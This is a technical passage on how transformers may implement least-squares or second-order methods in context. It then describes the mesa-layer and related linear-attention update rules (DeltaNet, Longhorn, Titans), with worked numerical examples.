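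An inverse requires division, and attention layers without a softmax only multiply and add. *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) gives this as a reason to expect iterative methods in transformers, because they replace the division with repeated multiplication and addition. One such method starts with q_0 = s_t and repeats

q_{j+1} = q_j + α (s_t − (S S^T + (1/λ) I) q_j)

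The bracket is zero when q_j is the exact solution, and otherwise gives the direction of the correction. Most of the computation is in S S^T q_j, which equals Σ_{i<t} s_i (s_i · q_j). This sum is linear attention, with the earlier observations as both keys and values and the current estimate as the query, so one layer can do one iteration at all positions in parallel. von Oswald and colleagues use Chebyshev iteration, a faster variant that also adds a multiple of the previous change, much like momentum.

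At the fifth step of the example, S S^T is twice the identity matrix, so without a regulariser the exact q is (0.5, 0). With α = 0.25, each layer halves the error. The first component of the estimate goes from 1 to 0.75, 0.625 and 0.5625, and the prediction improves from (0, 2) to (0, 1.125). The error shrinks more slowly when S S^T stretches some directions much more than others. The ratio of the largest stretch to the smallest is the condition number, and problems with a large condition number are called ill-conditioned.

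The two propositions show only that suitable weights exist. Whether training finds them is a separate question.

### What linear attention networks learned

von Oswald and colleagues started with networks made only of linear attention layers, trained on the fully observed task. To match the assumptions of the theory, they supplied tokens that already contained both the current and the previous observation.

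The paper's clearest result is for a single layer, which after training had the same loss as one gradient step with the best step size. The blocks of Proposition 1 were visible in its weights, along with some faint extra structure. When von Oswald and colleagues fitted Φ_0 as well as η, the formula reproduced the layer's outputs perfectly. When they averaged the trained weights with those of the construction, the loss hardly changed. The match was just as good when they replaced the orthogonal matrices with ones that shrink the state.

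This is strong evidence because it concerns the weights as well as the outputs. But a single linear attention layer can compute little else that would be useful here, so the result is weaker evidence about larger networks. Even for one layer, the result depends on the data. *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (2024) proves that training leads to the one-step solution for sequences of the form s_{t+1} = M s_t under a certain condition on their distribution. It also proves that the trained layer does not generally perform plain gradient descent on the least-squares problem.

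A control experiment supports the explanation. When every sequence had the same M, a single layer did far better than one gradient step, evidently because it had stored M in its slow weights. The weights had less of the expected structure, and six-layer networks showed only weak signs of preconditioning. The tests can therefore give negative results, and variety in the training data seems to produce the learning procedure.

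Networks with six layers are harder to interpret. Each head has two weight products of 40 by 40 entries, or 3,200 numbers. Most of the large entries lay in blocks that looked like multiples of the identity matrix, so von Oswald and colleagues replaced each block with its average diagonal value. This left 16 numbers per head, and the compressed network performed almost as well as the original. The compression shows that the learned algorithm is simple, but doesn't identify it. The task's random orthogonal matrices and random starting states have no preferred direction, so many algorithms for it would treat all directions alike and have weights of this form. Von Oswald and colleagues acknowledge that they could not connect the compressed formula exactly to Proposition 2.

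They instead used linear probes, which are regressions that predict some quantity from a layer's activations. One set of probes predicted the next observation, s_{t+1}, and another predicted the preconditioned input q. Both sets became more accurate in deeper layers and with longer contexts. The result for s_{t+1} is weak evidence, because these probes should improve in any network that refines its prediction from layer to layer. The result for q is more specific, since a network has no obvious need for this vector unless it is doing something like least squares. Still, a probe shows only that the information is present, and the network may not use it. A stronger test would alter q inside the network and check whether the output changes as the theory predicts.

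Some of the regression structure is also unavoidable in linear attention networks. Vladymyrov, Sandler and colleagues (2024) proved in *Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners* that, for explicit regression tasks, the prediction for a new input at every layer is a linear function of that input, whatever the network's weights. The coefficients of that function are computed from the examples. Training determines only how the network computes them, so finding a linear model inside it is unsurprising.

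### Evidence from softmax transformers

Standard transformers have softmax attention and nonlinear layers between the attention layers, so they could learn a different computation. Von Oswald and colleagues trained seven-layer standard transformers on all three tasks, this time with one observation per token. If the theory is right, these models must first build the combined tokens that the linear networks received as input.

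In the fully observed task, a linear probe on the first layer's output at position 50 recovered observation 49 almost perfectly, but recovered older observations much less accurately. Averaged over 2,048 sequences, this layer's attention weights went almost entirely to the current position and the one before it, regardless of content. Von Oswald and colleagues call this token binding.

In the partially observed task, the first layer kept about four previous observations, which also fits the theory. Suppose a point moves around a circle at a constant speed and we see only its horizontal position. We can't tell which way it is moving from one observation, but we can from two, and the next position is then a linear function of both. In general, the observations together must contain at least as many numbers as the hidden state. With five numbers per observation and 15 in the state, three observations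 are enough without noise, and the extra ones may help to average the noise out. In the nonlinear task, the early layers learned features from which a linear probe could recover the hidden transformation of the state. With these features, the problem becomes linear regression again.

Least squares in a transformer requires token binding, but so do other mechanisms. For example, token binding is the first half of an induction head, a circuit of two attention layers that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. What the later layers do with the bound pairs is therefore more important than the binding itself.

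Von Oswald and colleagues tested whether the later layers need their softmax by replacing one layer at a time with a linear attention layer trained to reproduce its outputs. They used observations with 4 to 60 components and contexts four times as long as the number of components. With enough components, the linear copies worked almost as well as the originals in every layer except the first, where the model needs the softmax to pick out the previous token exactly. This shows that the later layers compute something close to linear attention on this kind of data, but not which linear-attention algorithm they run or that they would behave the same way on text.

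As in the linear networks, the probes recovered both the next observation and the preconditioned input more easily at greater depth. Von Oswald and colleagues also compared the prediction errors of whole models with those of their constructed algorithm. A three-layer transformer's error fell with context length almost exactly as it did for three steps of the algorithm, and a seven-layer transformer matched seven steps (six preconditioning steps and a final gradient step). In the harder tasks, the match held if the algorithm received several past observations at once or the correct nonlinear features.

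The researchers had tuned the algorithm to minimize error, not to imitate the transformers, so the agreement is stronger evidence than an ordinary curve fit. But two different methods will also have similar curves if both come close to the lowest achievable error. The researchers also trained a two-layer network with one softmax layer and one mesa-layer, which solves the least-squares problem exactly. This network outperformed the deep softmax models, though their performance approached its level as layers were added.

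Von Oswald and colleagues tested their trained models on a new kind of task, a sequence x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2 and so on, where y_i = M x_i and each new x is random. The models' error rose at first but eventually fell, so they could use the examples. A model that binds every neighbouring pair stores the correct pairs (x_i, y_i) but also meaningless ones such as (y_1, x_2). Ordinary least squares showed the same early rise when given the same mixture of pairs. Training a separator token to go between the examples, with the model's own weights fixed, improved the predictions considerably.

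This error is hard to explain without token binding. It is weaker evidence for least squares, because a model that looked up similar examples among the same pairs would probably make the same kind of mistake.

### Retrieval by similarity

Looking up similar examples is the main alternative that von Oswald and colleagues considered. Instead of fitting a matrix, a model could find the earlier observations most similar to the current one and average whatever followed them:

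prediction = Σ_{i<t} s_{i+1} softmax_i(β s_i · s_t)

When β is large, nearly all the weight goes to the single best match. This is the algorithm of a full induction head, and it relies on a strongly nonlinear softmax. The later layers can be successfully replaced by linear ones, which is therefore evidence that the trained transformers don't use this algorithm, at least for observations with many components.

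The two accounts also differ in how performance should change as each observation gets more components. In many dimensions, random vectors are nearly always far apart, so even the best match is a poor guide to what comes next. Least squares doesn't need a close match because it combines information from all the pairs. When von Oswald and colleagues increased the number of components and lengthened the context in proportion, the error of least squares hardly changed, while the error of retrieval grew, even with the best β for each size.

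This comparison shows why retrieval would work badly on these sequences, but the way they are constructed favours least squares. In text, words often repeat exactly, so a lookup can work very well. The 2022 paper suggested that induction heads might be a special case of learning by gradient descent, which would make the two accounts less opposed than they seem. Both start with the same bound pairs and differ in how sharply the later layers select among them.

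### Gradient descent or a faster method

The other main dispute is about speed. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, argued that transformers converge too quickly for gradient descent. Gradient descent is a first-order method, which uses only the slope of the loss. A second-order method also uses its curvature. For least squares, one such method is Newton's iteration for the inverse of X = S S^T:

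G_{j+1} = 2 G_j − G_j X G_j

For instance, suppose we start with G = 0.25 to find the inverse of 2, which is 0.5. The next values are 0.375, 0.469 and 0.498. Each iteration squares the relative error, which goes from 0.5 to 0.25, 0.06 and 0.004. The method in Proposition 2 instead multiplies the error by a constant factor each time.

Fu and colleagues trained a 12-layer softmax transformer on explicit regression, with 20-dimensional inputs and up to 40 examples. They retrained the final readout for each layer to get a prediction from it, then looked for the number of Newton iterations or gradient steps whose errors were most similar to that layer's. From the third layer to the ninth, each layer matched about three more Newton iterations than the one before. The matching number of gradient steps grew exponentially with depth, and some layers made as much progress as hundreds of gradient steps.

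The difference was greater on ill-conditioned data, in which half the directions had 100 times the variance of the others. Fu and colleagues chose these directions at random for every sequence, so the model could not store a correction in its slow weights. Gradient descent needed about 2,000 steps, but the transformer still matched 21 Newton iterations, as it had on the easier data. Fu and colleagues also proved that a transformer with k + 8 layers can carry out k Newton iterations. Other second-order methods showed a similar pattern, so they claim only that transformers approximate some second-order method. Their comparison uses only outputs, so it does not identify the algorithm in the weights.

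A reply came from Vladymyrov and colleagues, who included several members of the group behind the gradient descent account. They analysed GD++, the algorithm that deep linear networks had learned in the 2022 experiments. It takes gradient steps but also transforms all the inputs at every layer:

x_i ← (I + ω Σ) x_i,  where Σ = Σ_i x_i x_i^T for the inputs at that layer

Vladymyrov and colleagues proved that, with suitable step sizes, GD++ converges at a second-order rate, because the matrix Σ at each layer is computed from inputs that have already changed. In terms of the original data, the highest power of Σ triples at every layer, reaching the 27th power after three layers. Newton's iteration roughly doubles the highest power at each step, while a plain gradient step raises it by one. Fu and colleagues accept the result and count it as support for their claim. The disagreement is now largely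 about whether to call such a method gradient descent.

Proposition 2's construction uses the original observations as keys at every layer, so it also raises the highest power by only one per layer. By the usual measure of error, no method with this limit can converge faster than conjugate gradient, a standard iterative method for linear systems. Fu and colleagues found that their transformers did converge faster. Proposition 2 therefore cannot fully describe those models, although it matched the error curves of the seven-layer models on dynamical systems. The tasks and model sizes differ, so both findings may be right. Repeating the layer-by-layer comparison on dynamical systems would help settle this.

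More recent work on linear networks favours the faster methods. In *Linear Transformers Implicitly Discover Unified Numerical Algorithms*, Lutz, Gangrade and colleagues (2025) trained linear transformers to fill in missing blocks of matrices, with nothing in the training to suggest a particular algorithm, and then worked out the learned computation algebraically. They found the same update rule in three settings, including one with the data spread over several machines, and proved that it has second-order convergence when all the data are available at once.

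Other results suggest that the learned algorithm depends on the task. Vladymyrov and colleagues trained linear networks on regression problems in which the amount of noise varied between sequences. The networks learned to shrink their predictions when the data were noisier, and did better than GD++ and several methods based on the exact regularised solution. *Transformers as Cross-Task Learners* (2026) describes theoretical results in which softmax attention trained from random weights approximates a corrected form of gradient descent in one setting, and regularised least squares over features shared between tasks in another. *In-Context Learning of Linear Dynamical Systems with Transformers* (2025) bounds how well deep linear transformers can predict noisy dynamical systems, but does not address which algorithm a trained model uses.

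Nearly all of these comparisons use inputs like those in training. An adversarial test instead alters the examples to cause a large error. If a transformer computed least squares, alterations that cause large errors in either one should also cause them in the other. *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) describes a 2024 study that ran such a test on linear regression. The alterations transferred poorly between transformers and the classical algorithms, and also between transformers that differed only in their random starting weights. Trained transformers can evidently match least squares on typical data while computing something different elsewhere.

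## The mesa-layer: attention that solves least squares exactly

Ordinary transformers seem to spread an approximate least-squares computation over several layers. Von Oswald and colleagues therefore designed the mesa-layer, a single layer that does the whole computation exactly. Each of its heads keeps a matrix of fast weights, as in linear attention and DeltaNet. At every step, this matrix is the best linear map from keys to values for all the pairs so far.

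### Definition and closed form

The fast weights Φ_t are the matrix Φ that minimises

½ Σ_{i≤t} ‖v_i − Φ k_i‖² + ‖Φ‖²/(2λ)

and the output is y_t = Φ_t q_t. The delta rule's inner objective covers only the latest pair, while this one covers every pair since the start of the sequence. The slow weights still produce the keys, values and queries, so training determines which regression problem the layer solves. Training also sets λ, separately for each head, starting from 1.

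Setting the gradient to zero gives

Φ (K_t K_t^T + (1/λ) I) = V_t K_t^T

and multiplying by the inverse of the bracket gives the closed form from the background section:

Φ_t = V_t K_t^T R_t,  with R_t = (K_t K_t^T + (1/λ) I)^{-1}

Linear attention uses the matrix V_t K_t^T, and R_t corrects this matrix for overlap among the keys. If we multiply R_t by the query first, we get y_t = V_t K_t^T (R_t q_t), so the mesa-layer is linear attention with a corrected query, R_t q_t. In Proposition 2, the early layers compute this corrected query approximately.

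A strong penalty turns the mesa-layer into ordinary linear attention. To show this, take λ out of the inverse:

R_t = λ (I + λ K_t K_t^T)^{-1}

As λ goes to 0, the bracket approaches the identity matrix, so R_t approaches λI and Φ_t approaches λ V_t K_t^T, which is the additive rule's matrix multiplied by λ. The factor makes little difference in practice, because the learned matrix that follows the layer can scale the output back up.

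We can now finish the worked example, in which k_1 = (1, 0) has the value 1 and k_2 = (0.6, 0.8) has the value 0. The two sums are

```
V K^T = (1, 0)        K K^T = [ 1.36  0.48 ]
                              [ 0.48  0.64 ]
```

Without a penalty, the inverse of K K^T has the first row (1, −0.75) and the second row (−0.75, 2.125). Multiplying by (1, 0) picks out the first row, so Φ = (1, −0.75), the exact solution that neither the additive rule nor a single pass of the delta rule could reach. A penalty makes both reads less accurate:

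| λ | Φ_2 | Read at k_1 (target 1) | Read at k_2 (target 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| no penalty | (1, −0.75) | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | (0.871, −0.565) | 0.871 | 0.071 |
| 1 | (0.451, −0.132) | 0.451 | 0.165 |
| 0.01 | (0.00987, −0.00005) | 0.00987 | 0.00588 |

Dividing the reads in the last row by λ gives 0.987 and 0.588, close to the 1 and 0.6 of linear attention.

### The intention layer

The same formula had appeared in a neural network layer earlier in 2023. In *Exploring the Space of Key-Value-Query Models with Intention*, Garnelo and Czarnecki (2023) looked for useful functions of keys, values and queries that attention cannot compute efficiently. They settled on regularised least squares and called the resulting layer "intention".

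They proved that neither an attention layer nor a transformer can represent this computation exactly. To test how well networks can approximate it, they gave each network ten input-output pairs from a random linear map and asked for the map's parameters. The size an attention network needed grew exponentially with the number of input dimensions. They also estimated that a transformer taking one gradient step per layer would need about 24 layers to reduce the error from 1,000 to 0.1, given 1,000 dimensions and a condition number of 10. Trained transformers may need fewer, since they appear to use faster methods than plain gradient descent.

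Garnelo and Czarnecki also proved that intention becomes linear attention as the penalty grows, apart from a rescaling of the queries. Their second version adds a softmax, V softmax(K^T R q), and becomes ordinary softmax attention in the same limit. They then applied the formulas, without training, to points from a linear map. Within the range of those points, both versions of intention reproduced the linear relationship well, while linear and softmax attention did not. The softmax version of intention cannot continue the relationship far outside that range, because it returns an average of the stored values, which cannot exceed the largest of them.

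Intention layers can replace the attention layers in a transformer, a design that Garnelo and Czarnecki call an Informer. They tested intention on tasks including few-shot learning and outlier detection. Intention's computation grows at the same rate as attention's, and in their timings it took roughly one to four times as long.

That amount of computation applies when all the pairs are available at once, so that one least-squares solution serves every query. A model that predicts the next token needs a new solution at each step, because the solution at step t may use only the pairs up to t. A text of 1,000 tokens therefore requires solving 1,000 least-squares problems per head.

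### Updating the solution one pair at a time

Each of these problems differs from the last by a single pair, so the layer doesn't have to solve it from scratch. The new key adds one outer product to the matrix inside the inverse:

R_t^{-1} = R_{t-1}^{-1} + k_t k_t^T

In 1950, Jack Sherman and Winifred Morrison published a formula for the inverse of a matrix after a change of this kind. Writing u for R_{t-1} k_t, it gives

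R_t = R_{t-1} − u u^T / (1 + k_t·u)

with R_0 = λI. To check it, multiply the right-hand side by R_{t-1}^{-1} + k_t k_t^T. Since R_{t-1}^{-1} u = k_t, the product is

I + k_t u^T − (1 + k_t·u) k_t u^T / (1 + k_t·u) = I

as it should be for an inverse. Inverting a 64-by-64 matrix directly takes on the order of 64³, or about 262,000, operations. The update takes on the order of 64², or about 4,100. The method as a whole is recursive least squares, which von Oswald and colleagues trace to Carl Friedrich Gauss in 1821.

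The layer doesn't need to store old keys and values, because R_t and V_t K_t^T contain everything about them that affects the solution. Its memory therefore stays the same size regardless of sequence length, although it has to store R_t as well as the matrix that linear attention stores.

### A delta rule with a matrix as its step size

The recursion also leads to an update rule for Φ_t itself. The closed form says that Φ_t R_t^{-1} = V_t K_t^T, and this sum grows by one outer product per step:

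Φ_t R_t^{-1} = Φ_{t-1} R_{t-1}^{-1} + v_t k_t^T

Now replace R_{t-1}^{-1} with R_t^{-1} − k_t k_t^T and multiply everything by R_t:

Φ_t = Φ_{t-1} + (v_t − Φ_{t-1} k_t) k_t^T R_t

This is the delta rule with the matrix R_t in place of the scalar write strength β_t. The matrix can change both the size and the direction of the write, whereas the scalar can only change the size of a write along k_t.

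The mesa-layer is a second-order learner because each update is one step of Newton's method, which multiplies the gradient by R_t, the inverse of the objective's curvature. The previous matrix Φ_{t-1} already minimises the objective for the earlier pairs, so their gradient is zero there and only the new pair contributes. Because the objective is quadratic, one Newton step reaches its new minimum, so the layer can account for the old pairs without processing them again.

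In the worked example with λ = 10, R_0 has 10 in both diagonal entries and zeros elsewhere. For the first key, u = (10, 0) and k_1·u = 10, so the update subtracts 100/11 from the first diagonal entry:

```
R_1 = [ 0.909   0 ]
      [ 0      10 ]
```

The first error is 1, and k_1^T R_1 = (0.909, 0), so Φ_1 = (0.909, 0). R_1 is small in the direction of the first key but still large in the perpendicular direction, where nothing has been stored.

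Reading at the second key returns 0.6 × 0.909 = 0.545 instead of 0, an error of −0.545. Here u = R_1 k_2 = (0.545, 8) and k_2·u = 6.727. The direction of the write is u divided by 7.727:

k_2^T R_2 = (0.071, 1.035)

This gives

Φ_2 = (0.909, 0) − 0.545 · (0.071, 1.035) = (0.871, −0.565)

which agrees with the closed form. The delta rule wrote its correction along (0.6, 0.8), and the read at the first key fell from 1 to 0.64. The mesa-layer's correction is almost perpendicular to the first key, so that read falls only from 0.909 to 0.871.

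The order of the pairs affects the delta rule but not the mesa-layer's solution, because the mesa-layer's objective is a plain sum. If k_2 comes first in the example, the delta rule writes nothing for it, since an empty matrix already returns 0. Storing the k_1 pair then gives the matrix (1, 0), which returns 0.6 at k_2, the same error as the additive rule.

### Training and the backward pass

Training has to differentiate the loss through every step of the recursion, and standard software would save R_t at each step to do this. If keys, values and queries each have 64 components, R_t has 4,096 entries, while a token's key, value and query have 192 in total. Saving R_t would therefore take about 21 times as much memory as saving those three vectors.

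Von Oswald and colleagues avoid this by running the recursion in reverse. Removing a pair is also a change by one outer product, with a minus sign, so the Sherman-Morrison formula gives the previous matrix:

R_{t-1} = R_t + (R_t k_t)(R_t k_t)^T / (1 − k_t^T R_t k_t)

In the example, the first diagonal entry of R_1 is 0.909. The formula adds 0.909² / 0.091 = 9.091, which restores the original 10. The software only has to save the keys, the queries and the last R_t. It then works backwards through the sequence, recovering each R_t just before using it to compute the gradient. This takes about as much time and memory as the forward pass.

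Computation time is still a problem because both passes process the sequence one token at a time. Once all the R_t are known, the corrected queries R_t q_t and the final linear attention step can be computed in parallel. But the recursion for R_t divides by a quantity that depends on R_{t-1}, so the steps don't combine into a product of known factors as they do in DeltaNet's chunked algorithm. Von Oswald and colleagues acknowledge that this slowed their experiments significantly.

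They also sketched a parallel alternative that approximates the corrected query by repeating linear attention, much as the layers in Proposition 2 do. The iteration converges only if rescaling keeps K_t K_t^T + (1/λ) I from being too large, and stopping early leaves an error. MesaNet, the later version of the mesa-layer, uses the same idea with conjugate gradient, a faster iterative method.

### Why forgetting makes the recursion unstable

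The mesa-layer weights old and new pairs equally. If it stores 1 under a key and later stores 3 under the same key, it returns 2 when there is no penalty, whereas the delta rule with β = 1 returns 3. The average is better when the values differ only because of noise, as in the dynamical systems, where M stays the same for the whole sequence. In text, the later value has often replaced the earlier one, and then the average is wrong.

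A forget gate could fix this by reducing the weight of old pairs. Von Oswald and colleagues describe a version of the layer in which each new step multiplies the whole earlier objective by γ_t, including the penalty. The recursion becomes

R_t = (1/γ_t) (R_{t-1} − u u^T / (γ_t + k_t·u))

again with u = R_{t-1} k_t. With γ = 0.5 for the second write, the layer returns 2.33 instead of 2 for the repeated key.

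The update rule for Φ_t keeps the same form as before, with no γ_t in front of Φ_{t-1}. Gated DeltaNet's forget gate shrinks the old matrix directly, whereas the mesa-layer's gate only makes R_t larger, so that new errors change Φ_t more. The old content stays until new pairs overwrite it.

The division by γ_t causes the trouble. In any direction where new keys arrive regularly, the subtraction limits the growth of R_t. In a direction with no new keys, there is nothing to subtract, so R_t grows by a factor of 1/γ_t at every step. If γ_t is always 0.9 and R_t starts at 10 in such a direction, it reaches about 380,000 after 100 steps and about 6 × 10^46 after 1,000 steps, which is more than a standard 32-bit floating-point number can hold.

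Problems start well before that point. Suppose the first 100 keys are all (1, 0) and the next one is (1, 0.01). After the first 100 keys, R_t is about 0.1 in the first direction and 380,000 in the second. The write direction for the new key is roughly (0.003, 97), so an error of 0.1 changes the second weight by almost 10. The penalty would normally prevent such a large weight, but after 100 steps it has shrunk to almost nothing.

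Keeping the penalty constant would prevent the growth, but it would also break the recursion. Each step would then have to replace the part of the penalty that the gate had removed:

R_t^{-1} = γ_t R_{t-1}^{-1} + k_t k_t^T + ((1 − γ_t)/λ) I

The last term changes the matrix in every direction at once, but the Sherman-Morrison formula handles only one direction at a time. *MesaNet* (von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues, 2025) lists the instability and the lack of parallel training as the original layer's two main shortcomings. The newer layer has forget gates but keeps the penalty constant, and instead of updating R_t it solves for each corrected query by conjugate gradient.

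### Results on dynamical systems

The first tests used the sequences from the previous section, where each has its own random orthogonal matrix M. When the tokens already contained both the current and the previous observation, one mesa-layer did far better than one linear attention layer. The mesa-layer's error kept falling as the context grew until it reached the minimum the noise allows, while the linear layer's error did not fall steadily. A network with six linear attention layers did almost as well as the single mesa-layer. In a variant where M shrinks the state over time, the mesa-layer again had the lowest error.

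Von Oswald and colleagues then gave the models one observation per token. The two-layer hybrid of softmax attention and a mesa-layer had only a slightly lower loss than the transformer with seven softmax layers, and it beat a network with one softmax layer and six linear attention layers. The mesa-layer could therefore replace at least five layers on this task.

The task favours the mesa-layer, however, because the data come from a linear map with Gaussian noise, for which least squares is the standard method. The experiment shows that training easily finds suitable keys and values, and how many ordinary layers it takes to get similar accuracy, but it gives little evidence of how the layer would do on other data. Even on this task, least squares may not be the best method, because it does not use the fact that M is orthogonal.

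When every sequence had the same M, a trained mesa-layer predicted better than least squares fitted to each sequence alone, and its error was very low from the first few steps. It had evidently learned M in its slow weights. Building an exact solver into a layer therefore does not guarantee that the model makes its predictions by solving the problem in context.

When a second mesa-layer replaced the hybrid's softmax layer, the first layer still bound each observation to earlier ones, but more weakly. This is probably because softmax can give almost all the weight to one position, while a mesa-layer has to separate positions by a linear fit, which the penalty blurs. The multi-layer language models in the next set of experiments therefore all began with a softmax layer.

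### Preliminary results on text

Von Oswald and colleagues trained small language models on the Pile, a collection of English text that includes Wikipedia articles, scientific papers and code. The models had 12 heads with 64-component keys and a context of 1,024 tokens. The first layer used softmax attention, and the remaining layers used softmax attention, linear attention or the mesa-layer, depending on the version. All versions of a model had almost the same number of parameters.

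| Model | Mesa-layer compared with linear attention | Mesa-layer compared with softmax attention |
|---|---|---|
| 1 layer, with shifted keys | better | about equal |
| 2 layers, attention only | better | about equal |
| 4 layers, with nonlinear layers between them | better | closer than linear attention, but worse |

The ranking was the same for perplexity and the in-context learning score. In the one-layer model, a fixed operation replaced the first softmax layer by storing each token under the key of the token before it.

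Scaling the keys and queries to length 1 kept the mesa-layer's training stable, as it does for DeltaNet. The longer feature map of Schlag and colleagues substantially improved both linear attention and the mesa-layer. In the one-layer model, the mesa-layer beat linear attention at every feature map size.

The feature map also makes the comparison less even than it looks from the parameter counts. At the size used in the larger models, it expands a 64-component key to 384 components. Linear attention then stores a 64-by-384 matrix, or about 25,000 numbers per head. The mesa-layer also stores R_t, a 384-by-384 matrix, for a total of about 172,000. R_t is symmetric, so nearly half its entries are duplicates, but even without them the mesa-layer needs about four times as much memory as linear attention. Part of its advantage over linear attention might come from this extra memory. Softmax attention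 would store about 131,000 numbers per head for the full context of 1,024 tokens, so the mesa-layer saves little or no memory by comparison at this length.

A fixed-size memory should be most useful in longer contexts, but in the first version of their paper, von Oswald and colleagues reported that a gap between the mesa-layer and softmax attention remained late in the sequence. They suggested that the layer might have trouble remembering long texts. None of these models used forget gates, which they left for future work.

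In *MesaNet*, von Oswald and colleagues trained the original layer in a model with about 400 million parameters. The model's perplexity was about 3.2 points, or 23 per cent, worse than with the newer layer, which they attribute to the lack of forget gates. Training was also about ten times slower, so they left the original layer out of their other comparisons.

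## How the update rules compare

The mesa-layer and DeltaNet fit different sets of key-value pairs, with different accuracy, and Gated DeltaNet also decays older associations. We can't tell which of these differences matters by comparing finished models. The test-time regression framework of Wang and colleagues separates them by treating every layer as a regression on the keys and values of the current sequence. A layer's designers choose how much weight to give each pair, what kind of function to fit, and how to fit it.

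### Weights, functions and solvers

In general form, the layer looks for the function f that minimises

½ Σ_{i≤t} w_{t,i} ‖v_i − f(k_i)‖²

and returns f(q_t). A weight w_{t,i} of zero leaves pair i out. In all the layers described so far except softmax attention, f is a matrix.

Forget gates correspond to weights that fade with age. If w_{t,i} is the product of all the gates since step i, the exact solution is a weighted V_t K_t^T times the inverse of a weighted K_t K_t^T. Dropping the inverse leaves a weighted sum of outer products, which the layer can update step by step:

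Φ_t = γ_t Φ_{t-1} + v_t k_t^T

Dropping the inverse from the mesa-layer gives the gated additive rule that Mamba2 uses. Wang and colleagues point out that this also removes the bound on the outputs, so they can grow with sequence length. This explains why designers of linear attention models often normalise the output.

Two small tests show how weights and solvers interact. The first is the worked example with overlapping keys, whose targets are 1 and 0. The second presents the same key twice, first with the value 1 and then with the value 3.

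| Rule | Overlapping keys: the two reads | Repeated key: the read |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | 1 and 0.6 | 4 |
| Additive, γ = 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.3 | 3.5 |
| Delta, β = 1 | 0.64 and 0 | 3 |
| Exact least squares | 1 and 0 | 2 |
| Exact least squares, γ = 0.5 | 1 and 0 | 2.33 |

The forget gate doesn't change the exact solution for the overlapping keys, because one matrix fits both pairs perfectly. When a key repeats with a different value, no matrix can fit both pairs, so the solution depends on how much weight the gate gives each one. Such conflicts are unavoidable in a long text, which has far more pairs than key dimensions.

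Softmax attention also fits the framework if f is a constant and pair i has weight exp(k_i·q_t/√d_k). The constant with the smallest weighted error is the weighted average of the values, which is the output of softmax attention. If keys and queries have length 1, then ‖k − q‖² = 2 − 2k·q, so the weights depend only on the distance between key and query. Statisticians have long used this method, called Nadaraya-Watson regression. The softmax weights change with every query, unlike those of a forget gate.

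Wang and colleagues illustrated the difference with layers that had no trained parameters. Each layer had to predict the next vector in a sequence of 256, and the process that generated the vectors changed after the first quarter. Softmax attention adapted quickly because the old keys did not resemble the new queries. Linear attention did worst. The error of exact least squares with equal weights also stayed high after the change, but the test did not include the obvious remedy, least squares with fading weights.

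### What a write does to the older pairs

Morrill and Zemel (2026), in *DeltaNet-PC*, derive the mesa-layer's update in a way that makes the other rules easy to compare with it. Let e_t = v_t − Φ_{t-1} k_t be the error on the new pair. The change Δ that the mesa-layer makes to its matrix is the one that minimises

½ ‖e_t − Δ k_t‖² + ½ Σ_{i<t} ‖Δ k_i‖² + ‖Δ‖²/(2λ)

The first term is the error that remains on the new pair. The second measures how far the write moves the values returned for all the older keys, and it depends on those keys only through K_{t-1} K_{t-1}^T. The third penalises any large change.

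Longhorn, a layer from 2024, leaves out the second term. It solves the problem exactly for the latest pair and otherwise tries only to keep the matrix close to where it was:

½ ‖e_t − Δ k_t‖² + ‖Δ‖²/(2δ_t)

The number δ_t, computed from the token, sets how much the new pair counts. The solution is the delta rule with the write strength

β_t = δ_t / (1 + δ_t k_t·k_t)

Longhorn's write strength decreases as the key gets longer. If a key has length 3, the delta rule with β = 1 changes the read at that key by nine times the error, which overshoots badly. Longhorn with δ = 1 has a write strength of 0.1 for the same key and corrects 90 per cent of the error. When all keys have length 1, as in recent versions of DeltaNet, Longhorn and DeltaNet have the same update rule and differ only in how they compute β_t.

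### A diagonal approximation

Tumma, Loo and Rus (2026), in *Preconditioned DeltaNet*, keep part of the second term. Their layer stores only the diagonal of K_t K_t^T, which is the running sum of each squared key component. With 64-component keys, this takes 64 numbers instead of 4,096. A running sum is also easy to compute in parallel, unlike the mesa-layer's recursion. The layer reads at the original key and writes along a key rescaled using these numbers.

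In the worked example with λ = 10, a diagonal version of the mesa-layer's update gives exactly the mesa-layer's answer, 0.871 and 0.071, because the first key lies along an axis. Rotating both keys by 45 degrees doesn't change the mesa-layer's answer, but it makes the two components of the first key equal, so the diagonal no longer distinguishes between the directions. The second write then goes along the second key, as in the delta rule, and the diagonal version's reads become 0.705 and 0.205.

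The approximation is therefore only as good as the alignment between the keys and the axes. Tumma and colleagues found that the main directions of K_t K_t^T were fairly well aligned with the axes in a trained DeltaNet with 340 million parameters. Correcting the query and correcting the write key give the same outputs if the preconditioner is exact, as in the mesa-layer, but not if it is approximate. In their tests of the approximate version, correcting the write key worked better. They also have a theoretical reason to start from DeltaNet. For keys and queries drawn at random from a sphere, its outputs are eventually closer on average to the least-squares solution than those of linear attention.

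The trained layer makes gentler corrections than this derivation suggests. For stability, the layer limits the factor for each key component to between 1/x and x, where x is at most 2, so the largest factor is at most four times the smallest. In the worked example, the corresponding entries of the mesa-layer's matrix were 0.909 and 10, a ratio of 11.

### Fitting a small network

Test-time training layers replace the matrix with a small neural network f. Its weights are the fast weights, updated at each token by a gradient step on ½‖f(k_t) − v_t‖². If the network has only one linear layer, this is the delta rule again. With a hidden layer, as in TTT-MLP, the network can also change the features it uses to tell keys apart. The hidden layer can also make the memory larger. A network with 64 inputs, 256 hidden units and 64 outputs has 32,768 weights, eight times as many as a 64-by-64 matrix.

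Nonlinear fast weights are hard to train in parallel. The gradient at each token depends nonlinearly on all earlier weight updates, so the trick behind DeltaNet's fast algorithm doesn't apply. TTT-MLP instead computes all gradients in a block of tokens from the weights at the start of that block. As Loo, Tumma and colleagues (2026) explain in *ParaTTT*, larger blocks run faster but approximate token-by-token learning less closely.

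Titans uses the same block method and adds momentum and weight decay:

M_t = μ M_{t-1} − η ∇ℓ_t,  Φ_t = γ_t Φ_{t-1} + M_t

Φ_t is all the weights of the small network. Momentum repeats part of each change at the following steps. With μ = 0.5, a gradient contributes its full size at first, then a half, then a quarter, so a surprising token keeps changing the memory for a while after it has passed.

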